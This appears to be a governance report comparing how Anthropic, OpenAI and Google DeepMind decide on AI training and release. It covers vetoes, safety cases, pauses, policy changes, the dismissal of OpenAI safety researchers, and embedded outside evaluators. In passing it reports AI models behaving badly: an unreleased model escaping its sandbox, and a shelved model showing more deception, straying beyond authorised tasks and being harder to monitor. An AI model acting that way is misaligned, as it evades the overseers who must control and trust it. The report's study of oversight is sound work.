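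| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Subject experts | Staff who compile the Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Risk assessment and governance staff |
| Reviews | Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders | SAG | A governance body that version 3.1 does not name |
| Advises | The same reviewers, in written feedback | SAG, with outside experts if it wants them | Probably the governance lead |
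| Decides | Chief executive and RSO; also the board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Chief executive or a designee | Launch Review forum |
| Can overrule | Presumably the board, though the policy sets out no procedure | The board, through its Safety and Security Committee | Not published |
| Can change the policy | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and RSO, after consulting the Trust | Chief executive or a designee, on the SAG's recommendation | Not published; the governance lead drafts changes |

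Of the other developers, Meta is the most explicit about who is in charge, naming its Chief AI Officer, while xAI's framework does not specify who is.

Anthropic and OpenAI also treat comparisons with competitors differently. If another company releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change, and it stays more protective than the other company. OpenAI's chief executive could make this decision alone, without special approval from the board. Anthropic's limits are looser because it has no rule that it must stay more protective than the weakest competitor, but its chief executive would need two more bodies to agree.

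### Vetoes over training

OpenAI has gone furthest in giving a safety executive a vote, though the vote is over training, not release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that companies should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star".

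*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. The safety case covers how training will keep the model aligned, how the company will contain it and how staff will monitor it. Another employee then writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the case and assesses the risk separately, and the training team must respond. The case next goes to the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

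Individual vetoes make a large difference if the people who hold them think independently. Suppose each of three executives at Larkfield would refuse 60 per cent of dangerous runs and 5 per cent of safe ones. One executive deciding alone would let through 40 per cent of dangerous runs. With three independent vetoes, only 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent, would get through, but Larkfield would also stop 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent, of its safe runs. If the three always reached the same view, the extra vetoes would have no effect.

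At OpenAI, two of the three veto holders are responsible for research. In July, the head of safety, Saachi Jain, was reporting to Mia Glaese. If Glaese is the vice-president who reviews a run, Jain might have to veto something her manager had approved. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice in September, and it is not publicly known whether anyone has used a veto.

Ordinary staff can intervene more immediately. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that alerts the safety, security and research teams when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary during training. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule is stronger than most of the rights in OpenAI's formal policy because staff don't have to prove danger first.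 But OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes to issue the alert, so a model could run for an hour before anyone stops it. The September guidelines propose an automatic pause when nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

The next table marks the points where people who write, check or challenge safety arguments have a vote.

| Point of decision | Who takes part | Vote or voice? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, internal review of a risk report | Stress-testing team and other colleagues | Voice |
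| Anthropic, approval of a risk report | RSO, with the chief executive | Vote, but the RSO represents neither the writers nor the stress-testers |
| OpenAI, whether the framework covers a model | SAG | Vote |
| OpenAI, whether to release a model | SAG | Voice |
| OpenAI, dissent report on a training run | An employee other than the writer | Voice, with a right to a reply |
| OpenAI, whether a training run goes ahead | Head of safety | Vote, under guidelines still being introduced |
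| OpenAI, critical alert during training | Safety, security and research staff on call | Vote, for an immediate pause |
| Google DeepMind, model launch | Governance lead | Unclear |

No row gives a safety case or stress-testing team a vote on release.

### Before staff can use a model

A model can do damage before any customer has access to it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI cut back its training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was testing it. A company may also use a new model to help build the next one, long before it decides on a public release.

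Google DeepMind has the clearest rule. It requires a safety case before high-risk internal use of models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with high hacking ability. At the higher "Critical" level, it requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, distinguishes between research in sandboxes, internal use after alignment tests, and release to customers.

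Most of Anthropic's published checks on internal use come after that use has started. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed in public. In its next risk report, it must explain how it decided to use the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable. The August 2026 report came out about a month after its coverage date, so staff had presumably been using the two internal models it discussed for at least that long. The RSO's general power to approve development decisions may cover internal use, but the policy describes no step requiring approval before that use begins.

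Anthropic is now trying out a delay before it uses a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one. Nolan reports that the wait will be 14 days. Amodei thinks the law should require perhaps 60 to 90. Even 14 days would give testers some time before the model's work became part of its successor. But if the 30-day deadline for the public analysis began at the same time as the wait, the model could spend 16 days helping to build the next one before the analysis was due. It is also unclear who at Anthropic could shorten the wait or grant an exception.

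### What happened when companies held models back?

In the first case, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards but is not publicly known to have delayed the release. It released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, its name for a set of protections against weapons misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need these protections, but it could no longer rule this out from its capability tests. Under the policy at the time, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision after internal review. Anthropic does not appear to have disclosed whether anyone argued for lighter protections.

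Eight days before launching Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the Level 3 security standard. According to its changelog, the new version no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal the model. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could do so, and that attackers were more likely to misuse the model by finding a general way around its filters. That argument is reasonable for biological weapons, where the main worry was a large number of users. But the company applied a precautionary standard to Opus 4 just after making part of that standard easier to meet.

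Anthropic delayed general access to its Mythos-class models until June 2026. It first gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations because the model could find and exploit software flaws. The RSP did not require this delay, since it has no capability threshold for hacking. In version 3.1 of the RSP, which took effect on 2 April, Anthropic clarified that it might pause even when none of its specific commitments applied. The company made the decision, but it does not seem to have disclosed who first called for restricted access, whether the RSO and chief executive agreed, or whether the board had a say.

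OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026 is better documented, except for who decided on it. Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. By 18 August it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and was keeping its largest planned run on hold.

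OpenAI attributed these decisions only to "we". Altman defended them publicly, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A few days earlier, Anthropic had concluded that its own most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its August risk report. Both companies were responding to their own models, so their different conclusions do not necessarily mean that one was more cautious.

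The episode also tested OpenAI's framework, which requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI continued some Astra training and evaluation under new security controls, while many other workloads remained paused. The company could argue that it had only preliminary evidence in August and that its new controls were the standard it had not yet specified. But it had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and it does not appear to have published that update before it released Astra. The decision may well have been sound, but leadership seems to have settled on an interpretation of the rule while applying it.

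In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Jain said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. This is the clearest public case of safety tests stopping a release. Testers presumably raised the concern, but it is not known whether Jain could have stopped the model herself, whether the SAG made a recommendation, or whether Altman made the final decision, as the framework provides. On 29 September, *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that OpenAI had announced a pause in training its latest models. The pause and the shelving may be parts of the same decision.

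Amodei announced a six-week delay on 30 November, but press accounts differed on what Anthropic had delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported that it had delayed pretraining, which fits Amodei's reported words better. Delaying pretraining probably postpones a later release but does not withhold a finished model.

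Amodei publicly announced and explained the decision, but that does not establish that he made it alone. Nobody has publicly identified an employee or team that called for it. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. It is not known what would count as enough progress, or whether the RSO must agree before training starts.

Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Investors did not seem to mind. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares closed almost 16 per cent higher that day. One day's trading can reflect many things, but the rise does not support the idea that shareholders will punish any delay.

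A statement OpenAI published around this time is weaker evidence of a new pause. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a post by Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the company, reports that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The summary gives no date for the pause, so it could be one of the August or September pauses. As with the earlier decisions, the summary does not identify who raised the concern or who had the final say.

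### A week to test GPT-4o

A launch date can limit a safety team's influence without anyone overruling the team. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed the Preparedness team's testing of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. Employees told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the team said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but acknowledged that the timing was tight. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners, but that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Improve the News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers Allege NDAs Prevent Airing of Safety Concerns* summarised the resulting dispute, in which critics said OpenAI was putting financial interest ahead of safety and defenders pointed to its new safety committee.

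When the complaint was raised again in April 2025, Johannes Heidecke, then a senior safety executive at OpenAI, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder. Automation can allow more testing in a week, but it helps less with slow work, such as laboratory studies or a second opinion from outside experts.

The SAG has the right to ask for that slower work, which in practice lets it request a delay, but leadership does not have to wait for the results. Whoever sets the launch date therefore influences how much evidence the SAG has, and may also be the person who decides what to do with its advice.

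### Who can change the rule?

Whoever can rewrite a safety policy can have more influence over a release than the people who apply it. Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever competitors did. In version 3.0 of the RSP, from February 2026, it replaced that commitment with promises that depend on the state of competition between AI developers. In the table, "highly capable" means able to automate AI research to the degree described in the policy's threshold.

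| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with highly capable models can make such an argument | Delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
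| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

The last row is not in the policy, but it follows from the other three. Competitive pressure is also likely to be strongest in that situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its promises do not cover.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic could no longer say in detail which tests would show that a future model was dangerous, or which safeguards would then be enough. It also thought that outside bodies should ultimately decide which safety arguments are adequate, because developers may disagree about what makes a good one.

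The argument against pausing alone depends on whether competitors would add more risk than the pause removes, which is very hard to estimate. Suppose Larkfield's models create one unit of risk a year and its competitors' models create four. If Larkfield pauses, its own unit disappears, but competitors may become less careful without its example and research. The pause reduces total risk if competitors' risk rises by less than one unit, or 25%, and raises it if the increase is larger. Anthropic's position is plausible for a long pause in a close race, but the company has not published an estimate of how much competitors' risk would rise.

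Critics objected to the removal of the fixed limit. Chris Painter of METR told Time in February 2026 that without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually with no single moment to set off an alarm. Another objection is that Anthropic gave up the commitment before competitors had tested it. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that the situation it feared, in which one company stops and less careful ones carry on, had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

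OpenAI paused some training in August 2026 without waiting for its competitors, and Anthropic postponed pretraining in November, so a company can evidently delay for a few weeks on its own. These delays do not settle the dispute, because the old commitment could have required Anthropic to stop for much longer, until it had safeguards that nobody yet knew how to build. Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. In his November essay, he proposed laws to limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. These laws would also apply to Anthropic's competitors.

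Smaller edits can also change when a rule applies. In February, Anthropic's threshold for automated research was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Anthropic revised it in April and again in July. Under the July version, AI tools can make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be without meeting the threshold, if the overall rate stays constant or slows for other reasons. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which has proved hard to define. Its reasoning may be right, but it was redefining the threshold while its models approached it. The threshold determines when some promises to delay apply and when outside review can become compulsory.

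The chief executive and the RSO, who must follow the RSP, also propose changes to it, and the board approves them. The Trust has a vote under the RSP when marginal risk plays a major role in a decision. It can give its views on changes to the RSP but cannot vote on them, even though the policy is the source of its vote. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders have no guaranteed time to object beforehand.

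The SAG, several named executives and others in OpenAI's leadership can propose updates to the framework that covers the company's legal duties. OpenAI's legal department runs the process and decides which updates are required. The Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board see material changes "for oversight", and OpenAI may publish the changes and its reasons up to 30 days after making them.

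## What happens when safety staff disagree with their company?

Most people who check safety arguments can only advise, so their influence depends on how freely they speak. Advisers who expect to lose a promotion, access to data or their job for delivering unwelcome news may soften their advice, even if the company changes no one's formal powers.

Consider the Larkfield reviewer who catches half of all serious errors. That reviewer's approval cut the chance of a remaining error from 5 per cent to 2.6. Now suppose that worry about the consequences leads them to keep quiet about two in five of the errors they find. They report only 30 per cent of all errors, and the chance that an approved argument contains one is

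(0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95) = 0.036

or 3.6 per cent. The chief executive still believes it is 2.6, because an error the reviewer kept quiet about looks just like one that the reviewer missed.

Internal auditors and risk officers in other industries usually have four protections when they disagree with management. They report to the board as well as to management, the board has a say in hiring and removing them, they have their own budget, and they can raise concerns without going through their manager. The published policies of the three largest developers offer little of this.

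| Protection | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line to the board | For written criticism of a risk report, but none published for the critics themselves | The board's safety committee oversees the process; no line published for safety staff | None in its framework |
| Control over hiring and removal | Not published, even for the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) | The chief executive or a designee appoints the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | None in its framework |
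| Separate budget | None published | None published | None published |
| Route around one's manager | Anonymous reports of noncompliance | A policy on raising concerns, with an anonymous hotline | None in its framework |

All three companies may have arrangements that they keep private, and Google has general complaint channels that its safety framework doesn't mention. But the protection they publish most readily, a route for complaints, is also the easiest to provide. It helps someone who has seen a rule broken much more than it helps a stress-tester who thinks an argument is weak and wonders what happens to people who keep pointing that out.

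### Complaint channels and the law behind them

Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously, and its board receives quarterly updates. Under version 2.2 of the policy, from 2025, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or could go to a board member if they concerned the officer's own conduct. Anthropic also promised to protect staff who report from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. The guarantee that at least 200 staff can read an unredacted risk report supports these channels by letting those staff check the report for false statements.

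Any OpenAI employee can report a breach of the Preparedness Framework under the company's general policy on raising concerns. OpenAI promises to investigate reports and correct any breach it confirms. Staff can request summaries, but these are less useful than a full report to someone looking for a gap in the reasoning.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include most people who write or challenge safety arguments. A developer may not punish them for disclosing information if they have reasonable cause to believe that it reveals a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting process, give each person who makes a report monthly updates, and share the reports with its officers and directors every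 quarter. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The Act protects disclosures only to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, so it doesn't cover disclosures to an outside evaluator such as METR. It also limits the subject matter of protected disclosures. The most common kind of objection in assurance work is that a section overstates what the tests show, which will rarely amount to a specific and substantial danger.

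There is hardly any public evidence that staff have used the internal channels. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many reports it has received or what it did about them. Anthropic has disclosed several breaches of its own policy, including late tests in 2024, but not whether an anonymous report revealed any of them. In the clearest use of a formal channel, OpenAI whistleblowers went outside the company in July 2024 and complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about its confidentiality agreements. Under SB 53, the attorney general must publish anonymised totals of employee reports each year from 2027, which should at least show whether anyone uses the state's channel.

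### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the end of September 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to conduct an independent inquiry. Jasmine Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. On 8 October the three published a letter to the SAG, the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Mission Advisory Council.

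OpenAI announced that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and a number of violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face inquiry, and does not appear to have described any violation in public.

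The three researchers have been more specific, each about their own case.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and senior executives knew of the work; he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details |
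| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety gave him his reason orally, and that he never received it in writing. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues also denied leaking a story to The Information about a model design that would be harder to monitor. They mentioned a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo, and said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised the rumour with them.

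The two sides disagree most plainly about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers wrote that the Hugging Face inquiry had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had a clear general rule on confidential documents but had not yet worked out what its staff could tell an investigator. The rules in force that summer and a list of what each person shared, and with whom, would settle much of the dispute. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for withholding such a list. The researchers have reason to present their own conduct favorably, and only they have described their conversations with the company.

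Koch and two other advocates for whistleblowers argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. This fits at most two of the three cases, because by Wang's own account, OpenAI's complaint against her was about an email inbox.

There was also a background disagreement about safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on whether people can still monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, and Korbak had investigated why this had become harder with Astra-class models. The letter urged OpenAI not to pursue developments that would make monitoring harder still. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, which OpenAI denies.

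The dismissals could make other staff more cautious even if OpenAI was entirely justified. Researchers who cannot tell which conversations with METR would get them fired have good reason to have fewer of them. The letter described former colleagues as already afraid to speak, though its writers had left a week earlier and were relying on what others told them. The letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This would take little effort and would help the company enforce its confidentiality rules. OpenAI does not appear to have published such guidance, and neither the SAG nor the board committee seems to have replied publicly.

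In the letter, the researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November.

### Those who left earlier, and those who resigned

The dispute resembles one from April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, for an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had asked outside researchers to comment on a document about safety preparations, after removing what he thought was sensitive, and that this was normal practice. He had also sent the board a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI said it had not dismissed him for the concerns he raised. Outsiders can't judge either dispute with much confidence because the decisive documents are private.

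When Jan Leike resigned the following month over OpenAI's priorities, Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. It then emerged that departing staff had risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice and released most former employees from the promise. The silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 was therefore not evidence that they were satisfied.

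Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. He had listed one of the first AI safety cases among his work there, so his departure bears directly on assurance. In a public letter, he warned that the world was in peril and wrote that he had repeatedly seen, at the company and elsewhere, how hard it is to let values govern actions. He did not identify a release he had opposed or a warning that managers had ignored. The letter is therefore weak evidence about how Anthropic treats objections, but Anthropic's group is small, so losing an author of safety cases matters.

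Jacob Coxon's resignation in September was more pointed, but he was not on the safety staff. He had done pretraining research for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both of racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Several Anthropic employees publicly supported him, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). One was Evan Hubinger, who started the stress-testing team and who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. A month earlier, Anthropic had rated the risk from its own July models as low. Both judgements can be right, because Hubinger's covers every developer and ten years of future models. His post suggests that senior safety staff at Anthropic can be blunt in public about the industry, but it is weaker evidence that a junior reviewer could be as blunt about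 a particular launch.

The speaker of New York's city council urged AI whistleblowers to come forward and asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

Staff can also disagree as a group and keep their jobs. According to the dismissed researchers, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for "pacing" the frontier, or slowing development enough for safety work to keep up. It would be much harder to dismiss 394 people than three. But a petition can only address a general question, because the flaw in a particular safety argument is usually confidential and understood by perhaps five people.

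### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access to the company. They would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. His reasons for acting now were the growing role of AI in building AI and the Hugging Face attack.

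The arrangement began a month later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR as the first team with this access. SecureBio and Accenture are also working as evaluators, and talks with others, including Hugging Face, were at an early stage. Six METR staff received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Six is substantial compared with Anthropic's inner ring, which may have only about fifteen full-time people, but the six must also learn the company from scratch.

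Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can, however, require redactions. In the first product of the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

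Readers must therefore trust METR where they previously had to trust Anthropic. That is an improvement if METR is independent, but *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) disputes that it is. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. In METR's favour, it is funded by donations, although developers give it free access to their models, and it publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. It has also twice publicly questioned Anthropic's reasoning about automated research. The objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's access is harder to answer, because banks have no such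 power over their supervisors.

Payment raises a similar difficulty. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture, and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is too large to depend much on one client's fee, but a consultancy that hopes for more work still has a reason to please its client.

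OpenAI's version is narrower. Altman called employee-like access "a great idea" on 12 September and pledged to match it. On 16 November the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fall short of the pledge, because each assessor gets only the access that an agreed project requires. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, testing claims such as that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. Safety cases are built from such claims, and OpenAI says the assessments complement its own.

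Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and mistakes, but it also means that Apollo can't publish what an employee says about a weak argument without the company's agreement or a document that proves the point. After October, some employees may decide not to tell assessors about such weaknesses.

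Embedded evaluators can strengthen internal teams or replace them, depending largely on what the company does with its own staff. So far the evaluators have built on internal work, as METR did with the stress-testing team's draft critiques, so a weaker internal team would probably have meant a weaker outside review. Evaluators can also help internal staff. An objection that a manager has dismissed is harder to ignore once METR raises it, and METR's staff do not depend on Anthropic for promotion. At Larkfield, an embedded evaluator could have asked about the contractor tool even if the reviewer had been too worried to mention it.

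A company that treats external evaluators as its independent check may wrongly see no need to give its own critics a reporting line to the board or protection from removal. Six evaluators with a fixed list of questions cannot attend every meeting where someone decides what to test, and they are likely to arrive after staff have chosen the evidence. They also learn much of what they know from employees, so they will be less useful at a company that frightens its staff.

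A legal requirement for embedded evaluators would address the problem of revocable access, because evaluators could publish an unwelcome finding without wondering whether the company would invite them back. In November Amodei listed embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, a speed limit on AI-driven research and wider pacing. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he says he wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and does not want compliance to shield a company from liability for harm. None of the five principles would protect the jobs of employees who tell evaluators where to look.

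## Did expected duties pay for assurance, or mainly for lawyers and compliance staff?

Supporters of a duty to justify safety tend to expect it to change a developer's staff as well as its documents. They reason that a company that knows it must explain why a model is safe enough should hire people who can do so, even if the penalty for a poor explanation is small. Critics expect the company to produce paperwork and hire people to manage it.

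Buhl and colleagues make the fullest case for the duty. They envisage a designated safety case team at each developer. They think even a weak legal duty could help, because a regulator with no power to punish would still gain experience in judging the safety cases it received. The UK AI Security Institute also recommends safety cases, as a way for developers to put their safety frameworks into practice. It is reasonable to expect that such a duty would lead companies to hire, but Buhl and colleagues do not test this.

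*Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, collects several doubts about them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, expects safety cases to have a fairly small effect on what companies do, especially the less responsible ones. He also worries that researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will convince themselves that it is. His colleague Buck Shlegeris thinks the field spends too much time on scenarios in which companies accept costly safety measures. Joshua Clymer, lead author of the template behind Larkfield's safety case, thinks writing safety cases is valuable because it clarifies researchers' thinking, but that publishing them is not worth the work. The prediction of a boom in compliance hiring extends these doubts to staffing, though none of the three made it themselves.

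Engineers had similar doubts about assurance cases long before frontier AI. According to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), critics complained that the cases suffer from confirmation bias and depend on a good regulatory culture for their value. If so, a weak duty under an inattentive regulator would achieve little. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes how frontier developers understand safety cases and their purpose, which suggests that a company could hire safety case writers and still get poor assurance.

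The two sides also disagree about which companies a duty would change. Buhl and colleagues argue that companies already managing their risks well would face few new costs beyond documentation. On that reasoning, a duty would mostly add paperwork at careful companies and new safety work at careless ones. Greenblatt expects the careless ones to respond least. If Buhl and colleagues are right about careful companies and Greenblatt is right about careless ones, a duty may produce little new assurance at either.

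### Other reasons to hire

Developers would have hired some of these people even without any legal duty. The table lists what one would expect to see under each possible cause.

| Possible cause | When hiring should rise | Which jobs | Which companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected duty to justify safety | Before a law takes effect, with a dip after the SB 1047 veto | Writers and critics of safety arguments if supporters are right, lawyers and compliance staff if critics are | All those under the same laws, to a similar degree |
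| The company's own policy | After it adopts or revises the policy | Whatever the policy calls for | Large differences |
| More capable models | When tests approach a threshold | Testing, safeguards and security | Those with the strongest models |
| Incidents in 2026 | From the summer of 2026 | Monitoring, containment and investigation | Those that had the incidents |
| Large customers | As sales to businesses grow | Security certificates and answers to customers' questions | Those that sell most to businesses |
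| A share listing | In the year or two before it | Sanctions, financial controls and reports to the audit committee | Anthropic and OpenAI |

Most of these causes appear in the companies' own recruiting. In its December 2025 advert, *Head of Preparedness*, OpenAI explained that it expected models' capabilities to keep increasing and wanted its safety standards to keep up. *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* cites both the company's policy and a more capable model. Anthropic had activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 under its RSP, so its Safeguards team needed more engineers.

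Customer demand explains OpenAI's *GRC Program Manager, Product and Customer Trust* role (GRC stands for governance, risk and compliance), which involves answering security questionnaires and supporting important deals. Anthropic's *Sanctions Compliance Lead* reports to the audit committee, among others, and does not deal with model safety. A company preparing to sell shares would want someone in that job even if there were no AI laws.

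The incidents of 2026 came too late to explain much of the hiring. OpenAI's *Security Preparedness Lead, Coding Agents* (2026) dates from 19 May, before the company disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The incidents better explain the pauses and transfers later in the year.

### Which came first, the jobs or the laws?

Anthropic was recruiting for assurance before any frontier AI safety law bound it. Its advert for a *Risk Manager, Responsible Scaling Team, London* was online by 19 May 2024, two days before the Seoul commitments. An advert for an *Evaluations Manager, Responsible Scaling Team* was online by July, and Anthropic posted one for a Safety Case Specialist on 26 July. All three adverts describe the work as carrying out the RSP, which Anthropic adopted in September 2023, five months before SB 1047 appeared in California.

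Neither a law in force nor the Seoul commitments can therefore explain Anthropic's first assurance posts, but a law that Anthropic expected still could. SB 1047, which would have required annual audits, was before the California legislature throughout that summer. The EU had already agreed on the AI Act, although its duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025.

The adverts show that Anthropic had regulation in mind. It hoped the RSP would "demonstrate the viability of these measures as possible standards", and wanted the new team to help "inform regulation". Its advert for a *Head of Responsible Scaling*, removed that November, adds relationships with outside testing and assurance bodies, including in government. Influencing a future law and complying with one are different reasons to hire, though the same person may do both.

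When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it argued that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. If so, developers' practices will match the law even if it changed nothing, which makes the law's effect harder to identify.

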